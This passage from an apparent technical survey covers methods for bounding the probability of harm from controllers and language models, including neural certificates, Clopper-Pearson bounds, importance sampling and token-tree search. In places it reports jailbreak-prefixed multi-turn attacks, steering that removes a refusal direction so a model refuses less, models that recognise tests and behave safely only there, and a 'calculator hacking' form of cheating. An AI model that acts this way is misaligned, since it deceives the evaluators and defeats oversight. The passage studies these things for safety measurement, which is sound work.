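Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) remove the separate verifier in *Training with Hard Constraints*. They study continuous-time systems governed by stochastic differential equations, in which noise disturbs the state at every instant. They compute the training loss from worst-case bounds over whole cells instead of from sampled states, so a loss of zero proves that every condition holds on every cell.

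### Results on small systems

The table gives average times. Those of Badings and colleagues exclude the initial training of the controller.

| System | State variables | Certified success | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks, including a pendulum and collision avoidance | 2 | 99.9999% | 42 to 175 seconds | Badings and colleagues |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | 8 minutes | Badings and colleagues |
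| Planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 7 minutes | Badings and colleagues |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 2 | 95% | 14 seconds | Kong and colleagues |
| The same | 3 | 95% | 11 minutes | Kong and colleagues |
| The same | 4 | 95% | 71 minutes | Kong and colleagues |
| The same | 5 | 95% | 32 hours | Kong and colleagues |
| XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | 95% | 23 hours | Kong and colleagues |

In Badings and colleagues' experiments, the controller and the certificate each have three hidden layers of 128 neurons, or about 34,000 parameters for a system with two state variables. On the pendulum, their implementation of the older method certified 80% success in 12 minutes and failed at 90%. Using logarithms and better constants allowed the new method to certify 99.9999% in just over two minutes. The new method failed to certify 99.9999% for the planar robot, and on a system with four state variables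 it certified 99.99% within 90 minutes in only five of ten attempts.

Kong and colleagues use smaller networks. The aircraft's controller has one hidden layer of 64 neurons. The five-dimensional example, geometric Brownian motion (a random process whose noise grows with the state), uses a simple linear controller, so it shows how far the certificate scales but does not test a neural controller in five dimensions.

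Kong and colleagues set the certified 95% in advance as a target. Every simulated run succeeded for the controllers they had trained together with certificates, including the aircraft controller. The true failure rates may therefore be far below 5%, but the simulations can only estimate them.

For ten dimensions, where checking every cell is infeasible, Kong and colleagues check the conditions at a million random states. The check takes about 94 seconds and establishes, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, that the conditions hold everywhere except on a set with probability at most 0.013% under the sampling distribution. This is weaker than a confidence bound on harm, because the controlled system might pass through that small set on most of its runs. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate is valid only if the conditions hold there too.

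### Reusing a certificate after a change

If the dynamics change in only part of the state space, a certificate for the old dynamics may still give a bound. Suppose the random walk that goes up with probability 0.3 starts to follow unknown rules at positions 5 and above. To cause harm, it must first reach 5. Dividing V by V(5) gives a certificate for reaching 5, so the probability of doing so is at most V(0)/V(5) = (3/7)^5, or about 1.4%. The bound on harm therefore rises from 0.02% to 1.4%, whatever the new rules are.

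Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, apply this idea to neural certificates. If m is the lowest value of the certificate in the affected region, on the scale where V is at most 1 at the start, the new guarantee is

the smaller of ρ and 1 − 1/m

They prove that the old certificate cannot support a higher figure without assumptions about the new behaviour. If m is below 1, it cannot support any figure.

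Their example is a robot that moves between the rooms of a warehouse. One certificate guarantees with probability at least 0.88 that the robot gets from room 4 to room 5 without hitting a wall. After something unknown happens in room 2, which is not on that route, the guarantee falls to 0.70. Training a new certificate from scratch took 919 seconds on average, while reusing the old one took about a thousandth of that.

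For longer journeys, the robot follows a chain of controllers, and the guarantee for the whole journey is the product of their individual guarantees. When room 2 became unusable, a detour through four other controllers still had a guarantee of 0.88 × 0.84 × 0.75 × 0.62, or about 0.34. This bound is sound, but it allows failure on up to about two journeys in three. The system has only two state variables and very little noise, so the bound is weak because of the certificates and the chaining, and the robot may fail less often than the bound allows.

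### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning already produces a similar function on states, the value function of a policy. It gives the expected total of future rewards from each state, with a discount factor γ below 1 reducing the weight of later rewards. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that, with suitable rewards, the value function is a certificate.

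The simplest case is a policy that always reaches a target and then stays there. Let the reward be 1 for every step in the target and 0 elsewhere. A run that arrives after T steps has a total discounted reward of γ^T/(1 − γ), so the value function rises in expectation as the system approaches the target. The maximum total is 1/(1 − γ). Subtracting the value function from this maximum gives a function that is never negative and falls in expectation until the system arrives, as a certificate should.

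Their theorems cover any requirement in linear temporal logic, a language for properties of whole runs, such as "visit a and b again and again and never enter h". They hold for continuous as well as finite state spaces. The policy must satisfy the requirement with probability 1, and certain expected waiting times must have a fixed upper limit.

The experiments used finite problems in which an agent moves around a 20-by-20 grid with walls. Each attempted move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and sideways otherwise. For each of eight requirements, Abate and colleagues took one policy that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that does not. They computed the value functions exactly by solving systems of linear equations. The check accepted all eight certificates for the satisfying policies and rejected the other eight, in agreement with the model checker PRISM. A model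 checker can handle this grid without a certificate, so the experiments confirm the theory but don't show that it helps on larger problems. Abate and colleagues leave value functions represented by neural networks to future work.

A certificate of this kind also cannot express "harm in at most one run in a million", because it only proves that something holds with probability 1. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses quantitative value functions with stochastic policies. One of these functions, v, equals 1 on the target, 0 on unsafe states, and elsewhere γ times its expected value after one step. A run that reaches the target safely after T steps contributes γ^T to v, and every other run contributes 0. Since γ^T is at most 1, v is a lower bound on the probability of reaching the target safely.

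The discount makes this bound loose for long tasks. If a policy always succeeds after exactly 100 steps and γ is 0.99, then v is 0.99^100, so the guarantee is only 37%. To certify 99.9999% over 100 steps, 1 − γ must be at most about 10⁻⁸.

A trained network satisfies the equation for v only approximately, so its output is an estimate until somebody checks that v never exceeds the right-hand side of its own equation. Because the equation includes a discount, any bounded function that passes this check over the whole state space is a true lower bound. Without the discount, the check would be the unsound mirrored rule for lower bounds. For the agent that never finishes, the discounted condition becomes c ≤ 0.99c, which no positive number satisfies. Rather than carry out this check, Pan and colleagues train with a rescaled value that corrects for the discount and test the resulting policies in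 a physics simulator, so the success rates they report are estimates.

### Interval Markov decision processes

In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Edoardo Bacci and David Parker deal directly with policies that output a probability for each action. They turn the network and its environment into a finite model that a probabilistic model checker can solve, rather than searching for a certificate.

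The model is a sound abstraction called an interval Markov decision process. It groups the continuous states into regions and gives a range for each action's probability within a region. The model checker uses the worst-case values in these ranges, so the maximum probability of harm it computes is an upper bound for the real policy.

The ranges come from analyzing the network. Its hidden neurons are ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. A mixed-integer linear program can represent such a network exactly, with one yes-or-no variable for each neuron, and a solver can find the highest and lowest scores in the region. If there are two actions, their softmax probabilities depend only on the difference between their scores.

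The delivery robot, for example, crashes on 1% of fast steps and 0.1% of slow ones. Suppose that throughout some region the score for "fast" is between 0.41 and 1.39 below the score for "slow". The network then chooses "fast" with a probability between 0.20 and 0.40. If the robot stays in this region until it arrives or crashes, the worst case is a probability of 0.40 at every step, which makes the crash probability 1.42%. A probability of 0.20 at every step would make it 1.07%.

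When a range is too wide to be useful, Bacci and Parker split the region. They sample the policy at points inside it and look for the split that best separates points where an action is likely from points where it is unlikely. If one half of the robot's region had a range of 0.20 to 0.25, the bound for a robot that stays in that half would fall to 1.17%.

The model must also specify where each action leads. For every region and action, Bacci and Parker compute a shape that encloses all possible next states. These shapes are usually a little too large, and the excess accumulates from step to step, so the method works best over short runs. They bounded the probability of failure within a limited number of steps for three small tasks: keeping a ball bouncing, keeping a car from hitting the one in front, and balancing a pendulum.

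### Why the methods stop at a few dimensions

Both methods have to cover the whole state space with cells or regions, and the number needed grows exponentially with the dimension. In the earlier example, V was certain to decrease within 0.005 of a cell's centre. If distance is the sum of the differences in each coordinate, as Badings and colleagues measure it, covering a state space with sides of length 1 takes 100 cells in one dimension, 40,000 in two, 27 million in three and 26 billion in four.

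Splitting cells only where necessary slows this growth but does not stop it. Kong and colleagues needed 607 cells in two dimensions and 342,208 in five, and the running time rose about twentyfold with each added dimension. If that rate continued, six dimensions would take almost a month and ten would take more than 10,000 years.

Larger networks are also harder to certify. Bounds tend to loosen as they pass through more layers, so the cells need to be even smaller. Exact methods avoid this looseness, but in the worst case their computation doubles with each additional ReLU unit.

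Polynomial certificates, which Mazouz and colleagues use, need no cells. A polynomial of degree 4 has 15 terms in two variables and 1,001 in ten, so the computation grows far more slowly with dimension than it does with cells. But their method assumes that the dynamics and the controller are also polynomials. To apply it to a neural controller, one would first have to replace the controller with a polynomial approximation and prove a bound on the error.

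### What a language model lacks

A language model's state is its text so far. The network represents each token by thousands of numbers, so a text of 1,000 tokens corresponds to a point in a space with millions of dimensions. Checking cells also relies on nearby states behaving alike, but Angell and colleagues' estimates for reworded prompts suggest that nearby states often behave differently, so even a small cell might contain both safe and dangerous texts.

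The requirement of known dynamics is easier to meet for a single response, because the software appends each sampled token to the text. When an agent browses the web or talks to people, no known equation describes what happens next. But model checking is possible when a language model picks the moves in an environment with known rules and few states.

For a single response, the probability V that the finished response will be harmful, given the text so far, is a perfect certificate. The expected value of V after one more token equals its current value, and V equals 1 once a harmful response is complete. A classifier trained to predict eventual harm from partial text approximates V and could serve as a candidate certificate.

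Checking the candidate at one text is feasible because it means scoring up to 50,000 possible next tokens. But a proof would need the inequality to hold at every text the model could produce. Checking a random sample could show that violations are rare, but as with the ten-dimensional systems, the exceptions might be the texts that lead to harm.

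## What random samples can establish

With random sampling, a tester can compute a confidence bound by counting the harmful outcomes in repeated runs, without covering the state space or having access to the model's weights. The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the model or the length of its responses. Any proof about a language model should be compared with this method.

### The bound from zero failures

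Suppose a tester draws n responses to a prompt and the harm oracle labels all of them harmless. If each response is harmful with probability p and the draws are independent, a clean sample has probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. To certify a limit of one in a million, the tester needs 2,995,731 clean responses. The bound is wrong only if p is above it and the sample still comes out clean, which happens less than 5% of the time.

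This is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. If k of the n responses are harmful, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer harmful responses would have probability 5%. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided version, which splits the permitted error between an upper and a lower bound. At 95% confidence, its upper bound for a sample with no harmful responses is about 3.7/n.

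The number of samples needed grows slowly as the required confidence rises, but quickly as the limit is lowered. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% takes 4.6 times as many samples, while lowering the limit from one in a million to one in a billion takes a thousand times as many.

A safe system can also fail the test, and to pass reliably it has to be much safer than the limit requires. If the limit is one harmful response in a million and the true rate is half that, 3 million responses are all harmless only 22% of the time. If the true rate is a tenth of the limit, they are all harmless 74% of the time.

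These numbers are for one prompt. For bounds on 313 prompts to all hold with 95% confidence, the union bound lets each have an error probability of 0.05/313. That takes 8.7 million clean responses per prompt, or 2.7 billion in total. A template that can be filled in a trillion ways has too many versions to sample, so a worst-case guarantee would need some kind of proof.

### Independent draws from a fixed distribution

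If the requirement limits the average probability of harm over prompts, the tester can draw a new prompt for every response. Three million prompt-response pairs with no harmful response then bound that average at one in a million.

Sampling 3,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts takes less effort than drawing a new prompt for every response, but the resulting 3 million responses are not independent draws from the distribution of prompts and responses. If, as before, only one prompt in 10,000 triggers harm but always does so, a set of 1,000 prompts will include no such prompt about 90% of the time. In that case, the tester would see 3 million harmless responses and report a bound of one in a million, when the true average is a hundred times higher.

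*Lumos* guards against this mistake by having the user write the prompt distribution as a program. The program begins by declaring the confidence level, the number of samples and the statistical method, such as Clopper-Pearson. The software then runs the program to generate independent samples.

The distribution must also stay fixed, so a new model version, temperature or group of users requires new samples.

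About 3,000 rounds without harm are enough to bound an agent's probability of harm per round at 0.001. This bound is only an average over the histories in ordinary runs, so it cannot be used in the earlier agent proof, which requires a bound that holds for every history.

### Checking the results along the way

The Clopper-Pearson calculation assumes that the tester fixed n in advance. In practice, testers look at results as they arrive, and each harmful response makes the bound jump, so they are tempted to stop while the bound is low.

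Suppose the true rate is exactly one in a million and a tester wants to show that it is lower. The bound reaches the target after 3.00 million samples if no responses are harmful, and after 4.74, 6.30 or 7.75 million if one, two or three are. A tester who keeps sampling after each failed check and stops as soon as the bound is low enough has several chances to make a false claim. The probability of a false claim is 5% at the first check and 11% by the fourth, and it approaches 100% if the tester continues indefinitely.

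A confidence sequence solves this problem. As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains, an ordinary method gives a bound that is correct with probability 95% at each sample size n taken separately, while a confidence sequence gives bounds that are all correct at once with probability 95%. The tester can therefore check the bound after each response and stop for any reason.

One construction uses a supermartingale, like the safety certificates for controllers. The tester starts a score at 1 and updates it after each response. A harmless response multiplies the score by (1 − 10⁻⁷)/(1 − 10⁻⁶), which is just over 1, and a harmful one multiplies it by 0.1. Each factor is the probability of that outcome if the harm rate is one in ten million, divided by its probability if the rate is one in a million. If the true rate is one in a million or higher, the expected score never rises, so the probability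 that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, by the same argument that bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Once the score reaches 20, the tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

| Harmful responses so far | Clean responses needed, n fixed in advance | Clean responses needed, continuous checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 million | 3.33 million |
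| 1 | 4.74 million | 5.89 million |
| 2 | 6.30 million | 8.45 million |

This is a version of a test that Abraham Wald published in 1945. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, develop more general bounds that keep tightening as data arrive. One of their intervals stays less than twice as wide as an ordinary fixed-sample interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size. The extra width is modest and the interval remains valid whenever sampling stops, so there is little reason to use fixed-sample bounds for a continuously monitored system.

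### Confidence bounds for conversations

The same binomial calculation works for whole conversations if the tester can draw them at random. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) starts from 68 harmful goals involving cybercrime or chemical and biological weapons. For each goal, it generates 100 related but milder questions and links those with similar meanings in a graph. A conversation is a random sequence of these questions.

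The simulations include several kinds of user. One picks questions independently, sometimes putting a jailbreak prompt in front. Another follows links in the graph, so each question is related to the one before, and sometimes must end near the harmful goal. An adaptive user moves towards the goal when the model answers and away from it when the model refuses. Another language model, GPT-4o, judges whether any response reveals the harmful information.

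The results are 95% confidence intervals, and the probability is over the random sequence of questions. For independent cybercrime questions with occasional jailbreaks, the median interval across goals was 72% to 94% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0% to 7.1% for Amazon's Nova Premier.

Each interval came from only 50 conversations, so with this method the upper bound cannot be lower than 1 − 0.025^(1/50) = 7.1%. The test therefore cannot distinguish a model that fails once in 100 conversations from one that fails once in a million. It is much better at showing that a model is dangerous. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the lower bound exceeded the failure rate on isolated questions by more than five percentage points in 157 of 160 cases, so testing single questions would have missed much of the danger. Models often refused a question on its own but answered it in the middle of a conversation, even when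 the other questions were unrelated.

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) gives lower bounds on a different quantity, the number of responses a model will produce before an unsafe one. These bounds also have a statistical guarantee that doesn't assume a particular distribution.

### Sampling from a less safe variant

If harm is rare, almost all samples are harmless and add little information. Importance sampling draws from another distribution in which harm is common, then corrects for the difference. Angell and colleagues apply it to a fixed prompt, so the randomness comes from the model's sampling.

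They make the less safe variant by steering. First they compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing. Then they remove part of that direction while the model runs, which makes it refuse less often. They draw k responses from the variant and compute

estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

where h(x) is 1 if response x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is its probability under the original model and q(x) is its probability under the variant. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the response's weight.

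For example, suppose the only harmful response has probability 0.0001 under the original model and 0.1 under the variant. Its weight is 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. About 50 of 500 draws from the variant will be harmful, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001. The standard error is about 13% of that estimate. In 500 draws from the original model, the harmful response would probably not appear.

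Too little steering leaves harm rare, and too much produces responses that the original model would hardly ever give. Angell and colleagues also blend the variant's token probabilities with the original model's, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose the settings using 10% of the prompts. On a benchmark of harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 samples generally agreed with direct estimates from 10,000. Across their experiments, their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

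The result is an estimate, and it can be badly wrong without any visible sign. Suppose harm takes two forms:

| Form of harm | Probability, original model | Probability, variant | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.00001 | 0.2 | 0.00005 |
| Subtle | 0.00009 | 0.00001 | 9 |

The true probability of harm is 0.0001. In 500 draws from the variant, the subtle form has a 99.5% chance of never appearing. The estimate is then about 0.00001, a tenth of the true value, but it looks precise because the observed weights are all equal and the calculated standard error is only about 9%. In the other 0.5% of cases, the subtle response appears, and its huge weight raises the estimate to about 0.018, 180 times too high. The average over all cases is exactly right, as expected from the theory, but the estimate is too low in nearly every individual experiment.

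This could happen with a steered model if some of its harmful answers are unrelated to refusal. For example, it might give dangerous medical advice because it misinterpreted the question. Making it less likely to refuse would not make that mistake more common.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that the method needs roughly e^D samples, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions. For rare events, that ratio is a response's share of all harm under the original model divided by its probability under the variant. The theorem implies that an estimate from far fewer samples is very probably too low.

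In the example, e^D is about 27,000, which is still too few draws because the subtle form would probably not appear in that many. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for the estimate to converge on the true value. The sample size must be large compared with the ratio itself for typical harmful responses. The subtle form makes up 90% of the harm and its ratio is 0.9/0.00001, or 90,000, so the tester needs several times that many draws. But nobody can calculate this number without already knowing about the subtle form.

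Angell and colleagues could check their method only where direct sampling also finds harm. They left out requests for which 10,000 direct samples included none. Some of their estimates are far below that range, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. Confirming a probability that low would take about 600 billion samples with no harm. For Qwen2.5-7B, they report an estimate of 0.0 for the same request, although they estimate a 14% probability of harm for a reworded version. Softmax probabilities are never zero, so the estimate of 0.0 must be too low.

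The same data also give a valid lower bound. The estimate is never negative and its average is the true probability p, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20p at most 5% of the time. With 95% confidence, then, the true probability is at least one-twentieth of the estimate. Importance sampling can therefore show that a model breaks a limit even if nothing is known about the importance weights.

An upper bound is much harder to establish. For any variant, some set of responses has a total probability of one in a million under the original model and is no more likely under the variant. If those happen to be the harmful responses, the tester needs about 3 million draws, as with direct sampling. To use fewer draws, the tester needs some knowledge of where the harm is, such as a guaranteed cap on the weights of harmful responses. Blending the two models token by token in equal shares does give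 a cap, but for a 100-token response it is 2^100, or about 10^30, which is too large to be useful.

### Reaching rare behaviour in stages

Unlike steering, which needs access to the model's weights, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses only prompts and responses. It measures how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive output, not harmful content.

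The prompts come from an artificial distribution. A fixed rule, based on a small language model's vocabulary, turns 200 random numbers into 40 tokens. In the tests, the ten open-weight models always output their most probable token, so only the prompts are random. The two commercial models sample their responses, so those are random too.

To find rare behaviour, they break one small probability into a product of larger ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they wanted the probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens. Of the first 1,000 prompts, the top 10% gave responses of at least 878 tokens. They made small random changes to those prompts, keeping only prompts that still passed 878 tokens, until they had 1,000 again. The top 10% of this group passed 1,719 tokens, and the top 10% of the next group passed 8,118. In the last group, about a third passed 20,000. The estimate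 is therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

The estimate took 3,700 model calls. Direct sampling with the same number of calls would have found about one such response. In four cases where Eshra and colleagues also sampled directly, the average estimate from five runs fell inside the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from direct sampling.

The product is still only an estimate. The binomial bound does not apply because the prompts in the later groups descend from earlier ones and so are not independent. The method also works only if milder behaviour leads towards severe behaviour. Response length has many intermediate values, but if one strange phrase turns a harmless model into a dangerous one, anything short of the full phrase may have no effect. The stages would then not lead to the phrase, and the estimate would probably be too low.

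The choice of prompts matters at least as much. When Eshra and colleagues used a different small model to shape the prompts, their estimate of how often Qwen3.8-27B produces repetitive output fell from 5% to 0.09%. Both figures could be accurate, because they describe different distributions of prompts. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading the numbers as rates in deployment.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

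Some failures may be so rare that no test of practical size contains one. Jones and colleagues try to predict these failures by calculating each prompt's probability of producing harm, p(x), which is informative even when it is tiny, and examining how the highest values grow with the number of prompts.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have a harm probability of at least 10⁻⁸ and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has gone from −8 to −6, which is 0.75 times as large. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by 0.75 again. The riskiest prompt among 10,000 should then have a harm probability of about 10⁻⁴·⁵, and the riskiest among 100,000 about 10⁻³·⁴, or 0.04%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest-scoring prompts. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts a trend like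 this for many distributions.

The tests of this method used prompts that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. In most of these tests, p(x) was the probability of one specific harmful answer, calculated directly from the model's token probabilities, so the randomness came from the choice of prompts. Predictions of the highest p(x) among up to 90,000 prompts, based on samples of 100 to 1,000, were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the sampled prompts.

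These forecasts are estimates without error bars, and the ten prompts used for each one may miss a separate source of risk. If one prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that reliably triggers harm, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 2% chance of including such a prompt, and the trend among the other prompts would not reveal the risk.

Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches. They used importance sampling to estimate p(x) for any harmful answer, rather than just one specific sentence. Using 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests, they predicted how likely the rest were to include a prompt above various risk levels, and the predictions agreed well with the observed results. Errors in the estimates of p(x) would still affect the predictions.

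### Adversaries and recognised tests

These results apply only to the distribution that the tester sampled, and an attacker looks for prompts outside it. Wang and colleagues' adaptive user is a fixed procedure with a fixed list of questions, so even a perfect bound for it would not cover a person who invents a new approach. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt to the model and that test prompts come from the same distribution as real ones. More samples would make the results more precise but would not relax these assumptions.

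Tests can also differ from real use in ways that a model detects. Suppose a model recognises 90% of test prompts as tests and never causes harm on those. If 3 million harmless responses bound its rate of harm across all test prompts at one in a million, its rate on the unrecognised prompts could be as high as ten in a million. That higher figure is the relevant one if the unrecognised prompts are the ones that resemble real use. If the model recognises every test, the samples give no bound on its rate of harm in real use.

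A network with fixed weights computes the same probabilities whenever it receives the same text, so it can behave differently in a test only if the text differs from what it would receive in real use. One remedy is to test on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes conversations with an earlier model, removes everything after a randomly chosen user message, and lets the new model write the next response. Both the conversation and the response are random. In the paper's tests, the new model showed signs of suspecting an evaluation about as often as in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations.

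Researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases and compared the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. When a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, its predictions were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates hardly changed.

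The largest error involved a form of cheating that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. A confidence interval around the prediction would not have accounted for this error, because most of it came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how tools behaved. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In this case, the imperfect test environment caused more error than the change in users' prompts.

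Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000. By the zero-failure formula, ruling out a higher rate takes about 100,000 conversations without a failure, and ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about 3 million. Their data exclude business customers, programmers who use the model through its API, and anyone who attached a file, so the rates may not hold for those groups.

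OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that outside researchers rarely have such data, because user conversations are private. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and found the predictions weaker but still informative.

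## Searching a language model's most likely responses

Random sampling treats a language model as a black box. Someone with the weights can also compute the exact probability of any response by multiplying its token probabilities. A verifier can therefore work through the responses to one prompt in any order, add up their probabilities and obtain sound bounds on the probability of harm.

### Bounds from part of a tree

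The token tree of a prompt contains every response the model can give to it, and each branch is a partial text. Suppose a search has explored part of a small tree:

| First token | Probability | Result of the search so far |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | All responses are harmless |
| B | 0.2 | Half of the probability leads to harm |
| C | 0.1 | Unexplored |

The harmful responses under B have a total probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the probability of harm is at least 0.10. The unresolved mass, the total probability of responses that the verifier has not yet classified, is the 0.1 under C. If all of it were harmful, the total would be 0.20. The probability of harm is therefore between 0.10 and 0.20. In general,

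lower bound = mass found harmful

upper bound = mass found harmful + unresolved mass

If further search shows that nine-tenths of C's probability belongs to one harmless response, the unresolved mass drops to 0.01 and the interval narrows to between 0.10 and 0.11.

The bounds are sound because every response is either already classified or begins with exactly one of the unresolved texts. The probabilities of a text's complete continuations sum to the probability of the text itself, provided that generation eventually ends, which a maximum length ensures. Splitting an unresolved text into longer ones therefore changes neither bound. Classifying a response either raises the lower bound or reduces the upper one, so the interval can only narrow, and the verifier can stop at any time with a valid result.

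A real tree has tens of thousands of branches at every token, so the verifier has to leave most of it unexplored. The methods differ mainly in how they choose which part to explore.

### A fixed cut at every token

LLMChecker, a tool by Gross and colleagues, keeps the most probable tokens at each step until they cover a chosen share of the probability, such as 80%, or reach a maximum number, such as 15. All other tokens lead to one final state. The result is a finite Markov chain, which the model checker Storm analyses exactly.

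The rule relies on a few tokens having most of the probability. Across 153 prompts, the three most likely tokens covered more than 90% of the probability on average for Google's Gemma models, though Llama 2 needed more. Even so, the chains grow quickly. For five-token outputs from Mistral-7B, with 80% coverage and at most 15 tokens per step, the largest chain had 260,351 states and took about 13.5 hours to build and check.

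The share of probability left out also grows with every token. If each step keeps exactly 80%, five steps keep 0.8⁵, or 33%, and leave 67% unexamined. The cap of 15 tokens can raise the unexamined share. To leave out at most 1%, each step would have to keep 99.8% for a five-token response and 99.97% for a 32-token one.

For one short prompt about a player, LLMChecker gave a probability of 3.65% that Mistral-7B's text would eventually lean towards male terms. This is a lower bound for the full model, because the final state for leftover tokens counts as not having the property. If the unexamined 67% all had the property, the true figure could be as high as 71%, and higher still where the cap applied. Likewise, a result of zero does not show that the text the chain omits lacks the property.

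Gross and colleagues also varied the cap on tokens per step for a two-token response from Gemma-2B, with 90% coverage. With a cap of nine, the chain had 499 states and the probability was 0.4%. With practically no cap, it had 9,637 states and the probability was 0.5%. The smaller chain therefore left out about a fifth of the probability included in the larger one.

LLMChecker's advantage is that users can write temporal logic queries about the order of events within a text, as well as about the finished response, because it outputs an ordinary Markov chain. But its fixed rule uses as much computation on an improbable branch as on a probable one, which is inefficient if the aim is a narrow interval.

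### Expanding the likeliest branch first

*BEAVER*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in November 2026, chooses each branch by its total probability. Its algorithm keeps a list of unresolved texts, starting with the empty response, and repeats these steps:

1. Take the unresolved text with the highest probability.
2. If it is a complete response, run the harm oracle on it and add its probability to the harmful or harmless total.
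3. If it is incomplete, run one forward pass and put all its one-token extensions on the list.
4. Stop when no unresolved text has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε, or when the budget of forward passes runs out.

BEAVER proves that no search order reaches a given tolerance in fewer forward passes than always expanding the likeliest text. The proof uses the fact that a text is never more probable than its own beginning. Any search that reaches the tolerance must expand every incomplete text whose probability is above ε, because otherwise its list would still contain such a text. A search that always takes the likeliest text expands only these, because it stops once the likeliest text on its list has probability ε or less.

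The number of forward passes the search needs is also limited. The incomplete texts of any one length have a total probability of at most 1, so fewer than 1/ε of them can each have a probability above ε. For responses of up to 32 tokens and a tolerance of ε = 0.001, the search needs fewer than 32,000 forward passes, regardless of vocabulary size.

The theorem concerns the most probable unresolved text, but the total unresolved probability determines the width of the interval. Suppose one branch has probability 0.5 and splits into thousands of continuations, and another has probability 0.4 and always ends at the next token. BEAVER expands the 0.5 branch first and resolves almost nothing, while expanding the other would have resolved 0.4. But a verifier generally can't determine in advance which branches are about to end.

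If harm is permanent once it appears, the search can also save work by running the oracle on partial texts. *BEAVER* illustrates this with an invented model that answers a request to list files by writing a command. The oracle rejects commands that delete files or change permissions. If it can check only complete responses, the search takes eight forward passes to bound the probability of a violation between 0.09 and 0.42. If it can reject a forbidden command as soon as the command's name appears, the search takes five passes and the lower bound rises to 0.17. The upper bound stays at 0.42 because detecting harm early does not show that any other text is harmless.

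Large vocabularies still cause a memory problem, because each expansion could add 150,000 texts to the list. The implementation drops very unlikely tokens and, if the list gets too long, the least likely texts. It counts the dropped probability as unresolved, so the bounds remain sound for the full distribution. On the two harder tasks in the experiments, the dropped probability averaged about 0.02.

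### Results for five models

The experiments covered five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and three tasks, with 300 prompts for each task:

- **Privacy.** The model sees five names with email addresses and has to continue with the address for a sixth name. A violation is a response containing any of 3,294 addresses from the Enron emails, a public collection of a bankrupt company's correspondence. Responses have at most 16 tokens.
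- **Insecure code.** The model continues a C or C++ file from just before a line that a benchmark labels insecure. A code analyser detects violations, and responses have at most 32 tokens.
- **Toxicity.** The model finishes a provocative sentence, again in at most 32 tokens, and a classifier judges every partial text.

Each prompt also came with adversarial instructions to comply, so the results do not describe ordinary use. *BEAVER* reports the probability of *satisfying* a safety property, restated here as the probability of violating it. A prompt is "risky" if the lower bound on this probability is above 10%, "safe" if the upper bound is at most 10%, and "open" if the interval is too wide to tell. The table gives the number of prompts in each group, in that order. The last column gives the average lower bound and the average upper bound over the toxicity prompts.

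| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity | Probability of a toxic response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 | 9% to 32% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 | 68% to 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 | 61% to 99.6% |
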